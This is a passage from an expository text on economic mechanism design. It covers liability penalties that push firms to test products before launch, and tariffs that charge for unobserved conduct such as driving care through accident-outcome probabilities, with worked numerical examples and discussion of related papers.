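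A third firm, with a prior of 0.55, would also launch at −1.8 under this tariff. It would give up at a signal of 1.25, while the firm with a prior of 0.5 would give up at 1.35. A mechanism with such a pair of firms is not identifiable, but the proof above still applies to it.

### The maximum penalty still leaves too little testing

Poggi and Strulovici prove that if the regulator charges the cap after any damage, every type launches on weaker evidence than the regulator would like, even though this penalty brings the firm as close as the law allows to bearing the whole harm. They assume that l/π is less than L/β, so the penalty is smaller relative to the firm's profit than the harm is relative to the social benefit. In the worked case, the ratios are 2 and about 6.7.

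The proof compares what a launch is worth to each side. At a danger of p, it is worth u = π − pl to the firm and v = β − pL to the regulator. The two are related by

v = (L/l)(u − k), with k = π − βl/L,

and the assumption makes k positive. In the worked case v = 5(u − 7). One can therefore turn the firm's problem into the regulator's in two steps, each of which makes further testing more attractive. Subtracting 7 from the value of a launch hurts a firm that launches now for certain, but hurts a firm that goes on testing only if it ends up launching. Multiplying the result by 5 then has the same effect on choices as cutting the cost of testing to a fifth.

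The regulator would launch only once the danger had fallen to 0.6 per cent, whereas the firm would launch at 6.4 per cent, even though the product is worth more to society than to the firm. If the social benefit were 60 instead of 15, the assumption would fail and k would be −2. The two steps would then work in opposite directions, and the theorem would no longer determine whether the regulator or the firm wants more evidence.

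### Riskier firms need stronger evidence

Under any single tariff of this kind, a firm with a higher prior that its product is dangerous never launches on weaker evidence than a firm with a lower one. When a firm is deciding whether to launch now or keep testing, more testing can only hurt it if the product is safe, because it would have paid no penalty anyway. A firm that keeps testing must therefore expect to gain if the product is dangerous, either by abandoning it in time or by earning a lower penalty. Testing becomes more attractive as the firm thinks danger more likely, so any firm with a higher prior would keep testing too.

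This concerns the evidence a firm needs to launch, not how long it tests. In the worked case with a uniform penalty of 20, the firm with a prior of 0.8 tests for 0.76 units of time on average, and the firm with a prior of 0.5 tests for 1.17. The riskier firm needs a lower signal to launch, but it gives up once the signal rises to only 0.65.

The order can reverse if the regulator can collect a fee at launch whether or not damage follows. Suppose that each firm knows for certain whether its product is dangerous, and that the regulator lets firms launch at a signal of −0.5 for a fee of 4, or at −0.8 for a fee of 3.5. At any other signal the fee is 20, which is more than the profit of 10. The payoffs, after the cost of testing, are:

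| | Launch at −0.5, fee 4 | Launch at −0.8, fee 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe product | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Dangerous product | 1.5 | 0.6 |

A firm with a safe product gathers more evidence than one with a dangerous product. The safe firm's signal tends to fall toward the launch point, so the extra evidence costs it only 0.3 and saves 0.5 in fees. The dangerous firm's signal tends to rise, so it can launch only after a lucky run of results, which becomes much less likely as the launch point gets lower. If penalties were charged only after damage, the safe firm would expect to pay nothing and would launch at once.

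Poggi and Strulovici construct such a case in general terms, but the printed version contains two slips. It introduces the bad firm as θ = 0 and later treats it as θ = 1, which fits the rest of the model. It also reverses the two fees, since the launch point with more evidence must have the lower fee.

### Paying less for better evidence

A penalty that is always at the cap rewards the firm for stronger evidence only through that evidence's effect on the chance of damage. The regulator can do better by lowering the penalty for firms that had stronger evidence when they launched. Poggi and Strulovici show that with finitely many types, such a tariff can implement any set of launch points in which riskier types launch on stronger evidence and no type launches on weaker evidence than it would if the penalty were always at the cap.

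The tariff can be built in steps. The penalty starts at the cap for weak evidence. At the launch point intended for the least risky type, it drops just enough to make that type indifferent between launching there and launching where it would if the penalty stayed at the cap. It then stays level until the next type's launch point, where it drops again by the same rule. No type tests past its own step to get the next reduction, because the next riskier type is only just willing to do that extra testing, and the testing is worth less to less risky types.

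In the worked case, a tariff of 20 down to a signal of −1.8, 13 from there to −2.2, and 5 from −2.2 onwards leaves a little more than indifference at each step. It has the same launch points as the earlier tariff, but it no longer charges a firm with a signal of −1.9 more than a firm with −1.8. The table gives each firm's launch point, with its estimate of the danger at that point in brackets:

| | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.8 |
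|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 throughout | −1.34 (6.4%) | −2.04 (6.4%) |
| Penalty of 20, then 13, then 5 | −1.80 (2.7%) | −2.20 (4.7%) |
| What the regulator would choose | −2.54 (0.6%) | −3.24 (0.6%) |

Lower penalties make firms more careful here only because firms have to earn them. Lowering the penalty at every signal would make firms launch sooner.

Even if the regulator waived the penalty entirely for sufficiently strong evidence, the firm with a prior of 0.5 would not test beyond −2.04, where it puts the probability of danger at 1.7 per cent. To get it to test further, the regulator would have to pay it. Poggi and Strulovici allow negative penalties, which they describe as subsidies for unusually careful inspections. But in their model the regulator can pay only after damage, so it would be paying a firm whose product had just done harm. To bring this firm to the regulator's preferred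 −2.54, the payment would have to be about 104 million dollars, more than the harm, because the firm considers damage so unlikely at that point that a smaller payment would not cover the cost of the extra tests. Implementable launch points can therefore require payments that no legislature would accept.

### What the regulator learns after the damage

The tariff depends on the signal's last value, x, so the regulator must be able to establish x after the fact. In the model, x contains everything the tests revealed about the product, however long the signal took to reach it, because dangerous and safe products push the signal in opposite directions with equal strength. If a safe product's signal did not drift at all, then with σ = 1 the odds of danger would change by a factor of e^(x − t/2) after t units of testing, and the regulator would also need to know how long the tests lasted.

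The regulator could also infer the firm's initial belief from the full record of the tests. Under the uniform penalty of 20, the firm with a prior of 0.8 would have given up when the signal reached 0.65. If the record shows that the signal rose to 1 before falling to the launch point, the firm being tested must have started out more optimistic than that firm. Poggi and Strulovici assume that the regulator does not see the record, reasoning that it cannot observe every decision a firm makes while investigating.

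A more serious difficulty is that a firm may be able to choose which evidence to keep. A dangerous product's signal has only a 2.7 per cent chance of ever falling to −1.8. But a firm that could discard disappointing tests and start again would eventually have a file showing −1.8 for a dangerous product, and would pay the reduced penalty. The model rules this out by giving the firm a single signal whose last value it cannot falsify.

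Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, make the related assumption, in a similar model, that test results are public. They defend it for medicines because the law requires drug companies to disclose clinical trial results. It is harder to defend for products that firms test in their own laboratories. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that sellers liable for harm that nobody could have known about have reasons to test in secret, so that they can drop or repair a harmful product before the public detects the harm. They also have a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

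A penalty triggered by evidence of harm can discourage testing, even when disclosure is honest. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, study a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. The investigation makes any harm it finds public, and the regulator can fine the firm only with proof of harm. If the regulator would allow the product without such proof, finding a harm brings the firm nothing but a fine, so the firm does not investigate. In Poggi and Strulovici's model, damage triggers the penalty, so a firm that gets bad results can drop the product and pay nothing, which makes bad news useful to it. That firm learns the results before it decides whether to launch, while Figueroa and colleagues have in mind a product that cannot easily be changed once somebody has found the harm.

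### How much the cap matters

One tariff is enough under any cap, because the cap constrains the direct mechanism in the same way. The cap does affect how much care the regulator can induce by either method. Poggi and Strulovici assume that a dangerous product always does damage, and note that otherwise expected penalties can replace actual ones. But the cap limits the actual penalty, so the expected penalty may be too small to induce care. If a dangerous product in the worked case did visible damage only half the time, a cap of 20 would limit the expected penalty to 10. That equals the profit, so a uniform penalty at the cap would induce no testing.

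Raising the cap does not always help, however. Henry and colleagues consider firms that can withdraw a product after launch and do not capture all of its benefits, as with a vaccine that also protects people who have not bought it. If such a firm must pay for the full harm of a bad product, it gives up testing too early and launches too late. The best liability is then lower than the harm. At that level the firm still gives up too early, but it also launches too early, because having less at stake makes information less valuable to it. Poggi and Strulovici's theorem covers only the decision to launch. In the worked case, their firm also gives up slightly sooner than the regulator would, at a danger of 93.6 per cent instead of 95.6.

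Figueroa and colleagues find another reason to limit fines. If the regulator would ban a product whose risks are unknown, a firm may want to investigate them to avoid the ban. But if the fine for a known harm takes the whole profit, the firm earns nothing either way and has no reason to spend resources investigating. Limiting the fine restores its incentive, but leads the regulator to make worse decisions after the launch.

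Limited liability can also lead to too much testing when someone other than the tester sets the launch rule. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) considers engineers who test new features for a company, which launches those that pass. An engineer who shares in the gains but not in the losses may test features with a moderate risk of harm, because some will pass by luck. To deter this, the company has to expose the engineer to part of the loss from harmful launches, but limited liability restricts how much loss the engineer can bear. Poggi and Strulovici's firm has no such reason to test, since it pays for every test itself and needs nobody's approval to launch.

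## Noisy outcomes: pricing actions through their probabilities

The regulator in the liability model learned exactly how strong the firm's evidence was. Most outcomes reveal less. A careful driver can still scrape a parked car, and a reckless one usually gets home safely. Because their outcomes overlap, both kinds of driving fall into one group, so the principal cannot merge schedules by copying one for each group. But careful and reckless drivers have accidents at different rates. Statistical identification means that different actions lead to different probabilities over outcomes, even if the same outcomes can occur. The principal can then try to set charges on outcomes so that the average charge for each action is right.

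### Charging for conduct that nobody sees

Suppose a state sees only whether a driver has had no accident, a minor one or a major one. It would like to charge drivers for their conduct, by the amounts in the last column, in hundreds of dollars:

| Conduct | No accident | Minor accident | Major accident | Intended charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary conduct | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
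| Recklessness | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 |

Let t₀, t₁ and t₂ be the charges for no accident, a minor accident and a major one. The expected charges are right if

0.9t₀ + 0.1t₁ = 0
0.7t₀ + 0.2t₁ + 0.1t₂ = 2
0.5t₀ + 0.2t₁ + 0.3t₂ = 10.

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives t₂ = t₀ + 40, and the first gives t₁ = −9t₀. Substituting both into the second gives 4 − t₀ = 2, so t₀ = 2. Under the resulting tariff, (2, −18, 42), drivers pay 200 dollars if they have no accident, receive 1,800 dollars for a minor accident, and pay 4,200 dollars for a major one.

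The seemingly perverse payment for minor accidents corrects a side effect of the large charge for major ones. If the state charged 40 for a major accident and nothing otherwise, the expected charge would be 8 higher for reckless driving than for ordinary driving, as intended, but 4 higher for ordinary driving than for careful driving, instead of 2. Ordinary and reckless drivers have minor accidents equally often, and twice as often as careful drivers. Paying for minor accidents therefore narrows the gap between ordinary and careful driving without changing the gap between reckless and ordinary driving.

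A risk-neutral driver cares only about the expected charge, so every driver now chooses as if the state could see their conduct and charge for it directly. The state does not need to know how much each driver enjoys speeding. The same method works for any list of intended charges, provided that the outcome probabilities for the different actions are linearly independent, meaning that no row of the table is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. This requires at least as many outcomes as actions.

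Under this condition the state also gains nothing from offering a menu. Suppose drivers can choose between a flat charge of 3 and a schedule that charges 10 for a minor accident and 20 for a major one. On the schedule, care costs 1 on average, ordinary conduct 4 and recklessness 8. Careful drivers choose the schedule and everyone else chooses the flat charge, so the expected charge is 1 for care and 3 for any other conduct. The single tariff (−1, 19, −1) gives the same expected charges. According to Chakraborty and McAfee's *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, Melumad and Reichelstein found that a menu has no value under certain conditions, including one of this sort, though this one is not necessary.

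The salespeople in the earlier example did not meet this condition, because two types with two effort levels had four different chances of success, but there were only two outcomes to charge for.

Only the accident tariff produces the intended expected charges, so any rule that excludes it makes them unattainable. If the charge must be zero when there is no accident, the expected charge for care is zero only if a minor accident is also free. The charge for a major accident would then have to be 20 to give ordinary conduct an expected charge of 2, but 33.3 to give recklessness an expected charge of 10. A legal cap of 20 also rules out the intended charges, because they require a charge of 42 for a major accident.

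Drivers' conduct depends only on the differences between the expected charges, so the state can get around either restriction by lowering every charge equally and paying drivers when a charge is negative. Lowering every charge by 2 gives (0, −20, 40), so drivers without an accident pay nothing. Lowering every charge by 22 gives (−20, −40, 20), which keeps charges within the cap but pays each careful driver 2,200 dollars on average. If the state cannot make payments, cannot charge without an accident and cannot charge more than 20, the expected charge for reckless driving can exceed that for careful driving by at most 8. A driver who gains 9 from recklessness will then still drive recklessly.

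### When a penalty can match a target

Chakraborty and McAfee study the general problem, using the example of speeding on a motorway. Driving at speed x imposes an expected harm s(x) on others. If the police measured speed perfectly, they could fine each driver s(x). But they see only a noisy reading y, so they look for a penalty p(y) whose average at every true speed x equals s(x).

Fining drivers the harm that corresponds to the reading usually fails. Suppose the harm is x²/100 dollars at x kilometres per hour, and readings are right on average with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the true speed. A driver at 100 should pay 100 dollars, but would pay 101 on average, because readings that are too high add more to the fine than readings that are too low take off. Dividing every fine by 1.01 corrects this exactly. For small, unbiased errors with variance σ², Chakraborty and McAfee derive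 the approximation

p(x) ≈ s(x) − ½σ²(x)s″(x),

which gives 99 dollars for a reading of 100, against an exact value of 99.01. The police need to know only how harm rises with speed and how much the readings vary.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a suitable penalty exists. Suppose the accident table has a fourth kind of conduct, distracted driving, with probabilities (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). No other kind of conduct has these probabilities, so statistical identification still holds. But a group of distracted drivers has the same accident rates as a group in which half are careful and half reckless. Any tariff collects the same from both groups on average, so the expected charge for distraction must be 5, halfway between the 0 for careful driving and the 10 for reckless driving. The tariff (2, −18, 42) already charges 5 for distraction, although there are now more actions than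 outcomes, but no tariff can charge 7 for it while keeping the charges for careful and reckless driving.

Chakraborty and McAfee prove that such conflicts are the only obstacle when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. A tariff can implement a target if and only if any two mixtures of actions with different average target charges also produce different probabilities over outcomes. To prove the "if" part, suppose no tariff produces the target as its list of expected charges. Then, by a standard theorem of linear algebra, each action can be given a weight, positive for some and negative for others, so that the weighted sum of expected charges is zero for every tariff but the weighted sum of target charges is not. A tariff that charges 1 for every outcome has an expected charge of 1 for every action, so the positive and negative weights balance. After rescaling, the two sets of weights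 are two mixtures of actions that produce the same outcome probabilities but have different average target charges.

The condition is weaker than linear independence because it concerns one particular target. In another of their examples, the agent chooses an action x between 0 and 1, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is added to it, and the regulator sees only the whole-number part of the sum. That part is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. Every expected penalty is therefore linear in x, so the regulator can implement targets that rise in proportion to x, but not targets that rise at an increasing rate.

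When actions and outcomes vary continuously, the same condition guarantees only that penalties can come as close to the target as one likes. For instance, if the errors vary smoothly, a driver's expected fine also changes smoothly with speed, so no penalty can reproduce a fine that jumps at the speed limit. Chakraborty and McAfee add that a penalty close to the target need not lead to choices close to the intended ones, so an analyst has to check the resulting choices in each application.

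They insist on a single schedule because drivers don't negotiate contracts with the police before driving. But they mention a 1990 proposal in the Texas legislature, which never came to a vote, that would have created a menu of speeding fines by letting drivers buy coupons in advance to avoid modest speeding tickets.

### Noise in a measured result

In public procurement, the parties can agree on terms in advance, and economists have dealt with noise differently. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) studies a regulator who sees what a project cost but not how efficient the firm is or how hard it tried to save money. In the version that Laffont and Martimort present, the cost is C = θ − e, where θ is the firm's private cost level and e its effort. Without noise, the firm's choice of cost determines its effort, so the classic principle applies and the regulator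 can post a fee for each cost.

Suppose that effort e imposes a burden of e²/2 on the firm, and that the regulator reimburses the cost C and adds a fee of (12 − C)²/4, all in millions of dollars. A firm with θ = 11 does best by cutting its cost to 10, which earns it a fee of 1. A firm with θ = 11.5 does best by cutting its cost to 11, which earns it a fee of 0.25.

The regulator can replace this curved tariff with the menu of its tangents, each of which is a straight line. The firm announces a cost in advance, receives the fee that the curve gives for it, and bears a fixed share of any overrun:

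| Announced cost | Fee | Firm's share of overruns and savings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 0.25 | 50% |

The tariff is convex, so every tangent touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Whichever contract a firm picks, it never gets more than the tariff would have paid for the cost it achieves. It gets exactly that much at its intended cost, so its choice does not change. If the tariff were concave, the tangents would lie above it, and firms could gain by announcing one cost and achieving another. For a supplier who chooses how much to produce, Laffont and Martimort show that the best tariff is convex if the buyer values every unit equally and the distribution of types meets a regularity condition.

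Suppose the final cost also includes a random shock that averages zero, and both sides are risk neutral. The expected payment under a linear contract depends only on the expected cost, so the firm with θ = 11.5 still announces 11 and makes an effort of 0.5. The regulator's expected spending doesn't change either, so the noise doesn't make it worse off. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise their earlier result as showing that the best way to share overruns is linear. *On the design of incentive schemes under moral hazard and adverse selection* (Picard, 1987) studies incentives for agents with both private information and hidden effort.

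A single quadratic tariff can also work despite the noise, but only if the regulator knows the noise's variance. With a variance of 1, noise raises the average fee under (12 − C)²/4 by 0.25 for every firm, so subtracting 0.25 from the whole schedule restores the original fees in expectation. Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992), in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*, show more generally that linear schedules work for any unbiased noise, while quadratic schedules require knowledge of the variance. The paper also derives conditions that a plan must meet before either kind of schedule can implement it.

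The correction works only if the tariff is quadratic at every possible cost. The formula above raises the fee again once the cost passes 12, which few regulators would accept. Suppose instead that the regulator pays no fee above 12, and that luck adds 2 to the cost or subtracts 2 from it with equal probability. The firm with θ = 11.5 gets no fee when luck is bad, so it considers only the larger fee it gets when luck is good, and its effort rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Under the menu, its effort stays at 0.5, but a firm that announced 11 and ended up at 13 would owe the regulator 0.75. A regulator who wants a single schedule therefore has to know the noise. Without that knowledge, the regulator has to ask firms to choose a contract in advance and bear any losses.

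### Agents who dislike risk

Everything so far assumes that people care only about average charges. Under the accident tariff, the charge varies much more for an ordinary driver than for a careful one, with variances of 240 and 36. Suppose a risk-averse driver counts each unit of variance as a cost of 0.01. Ordinary conduct then costs this driver about 4 more than care, while it costs a risk-neutral driver only 2 more. If both drivers value ordinary conduct at 3 more than care, the risk-neutral driver chooses it and the risk-averse driver does not. The same tariff therefore sets different effective prices for drivers with different attitudes to risk.

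If all drivers have the same known aversion to risk, and the effort of driving carefully lowers their satisfaction by an amount that doesn't depend on their money, the state can still induce the choices it wants. It solves the same kind of equations as before to find how much satisfaction each outcome must bring, then converts those amounts into money. But drivers still bear the risk, so, as Chakraborty and McAfee concede, a penalty can implement the target without being the best policy.

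Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* calculates the loss in an example where a repairman's effort a determines a machine's average running time. The repairman gets utility 2√w from a payment of w and disutility a² from his effort. If the owner could see the effort, the repairman would get a fixed 1/4 and make an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time x, the best payment is (1/4 + x/2)², and the effort falls to 1/2. The owner's payoff plus half the repairman's falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmström proves that some loss is unavoidable when the agent is risk averse and effort changes the probabilities of outcomes smoothly.

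The loss disappears when some outcomes cannot follow the intended action, because the principal can attach severe penalties to those outcomes and an obedient agent will never pay them. In the accident example, careful drivers never have major accidents. If the state wanted everyone to drive carefully, it could charge 100 for a major accident and nothing for other outcomes. Ordinary drivers would then pay 10 on average and reckless drivers 30, while careful drivers would face no risk. This doesn't help if the plan lets some people drive in the ordinary way, because they sometimes have major accidents.

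### Agents who cannot pay

Carroll and Meng's *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise* (2016) studies an employer who cannot charge a worker for bad results. Output is the worker's effort plus a random shock that averages zero, and the worker sees the shock before choosing how hard to work. The employer knows only this average and the worst possible shock. A contract that pays a fixed share of output leads to the same effort whatever the shock, so the employer can predict its expected profit without knowing how likely each shock is.

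Suppose that an effort of x costs the worker x²/2, and that the shock is never below −0.25. To get an effort of 0.75, a linear contract has to pay 75 per cent of output, counted from the lowest possible output so that pay is never negative. The expected pay is 0.75, which is all of the expected output. The employer can instead pay nothing on output up to 0.125 and 75 per cent of anything above it. The worker still chooses an effort of 0.75, and the employer keeps about 0.28 on average. Even after the worst shock, the worker does at least as well by working as planned as by giving up.

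Carroll and Meng prove that a contract of this kind gives the employer the highest guaranteed profit if the shock has no upper limit. If the shock has an upper limit, a contract under which effort varies with the shock guarantees more. If the shock has no limit in either direction, no contract guarantees any profit. Limited liability therefore does not rule out simple contracts, but the employer again needs to know something about the noise.

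### Actions and probabilities the principal got wrong

The accident tariff pays 1,800 dollars for a minor accident, so a driver could stage one. Staging is a fourth action, with probabilities (0, 1, 0), and its expected charge is −18 under the only tariff that prices the other three correctly. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, prove a general version of this difficulty. Each additional independent way agents can shift the probabilities removes one dimension from the set of payment rules that bring about the intended actions. If agents can shift them in every direction, those payment rules differ only by a fixed amount added to every payment.

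A tariff that charges for the damage each outcome does to others still works when agents take actions the designer did not foresee. Suppose a minor accident does 5 of damage to others and a major one 40, and the state wants drivers to take this damage into account. If it charges 5 and 40, the expected charge for any conduct, including staged accidents, equals the expected damage, and the state does not need to know any probabilities. Matsushima and Noda show that when agents can shift the probabilities in every direction, a mechanism leads to efficient actions only if it makes each agent bear the full effect of their actions on everybody else, apart from a fixed fee. This tariff requires that the outcome reveal the damage and that the agent can pay for it.

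Other targets require the principal to know the probabilities, and small errors in them can change the average charge substantially. If ordinary drivers have minor accidents 22 per cent of the time and major ones 8 per cent, instead of 20 and 10, the accident tariff charges them 0.8 on average instead of 2. The problem gets worse when actions have similar outcome probabilities. If reckless drivers had major accidents only 12 per cent of the time and minor ones 20 per cent, the three rows of the table would still be linearly independent, but the tariff would have to be (38, −342, 438). The state would have to charge 43,800 dollars for a major accident to collect an average of 1,000 dollars from reckless drivers.

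Chakraborty and McAfee expect courts to resist penalties so far out of proportion to the offence. Large penalties also give defendants a reason to fight the case, and if some succeed, the expected charge differs from the intended one. But Chakraborty and McAfee think errors are small in most places that use penalties, because courts tend to throw out unreliable evidence. When errors are small and harm rises ever more steeply with the offence, their correction for errors lowers the fine. The claim that errors are small suits a speed camera better than an accident record, from which the state can infer very little about any one driver.
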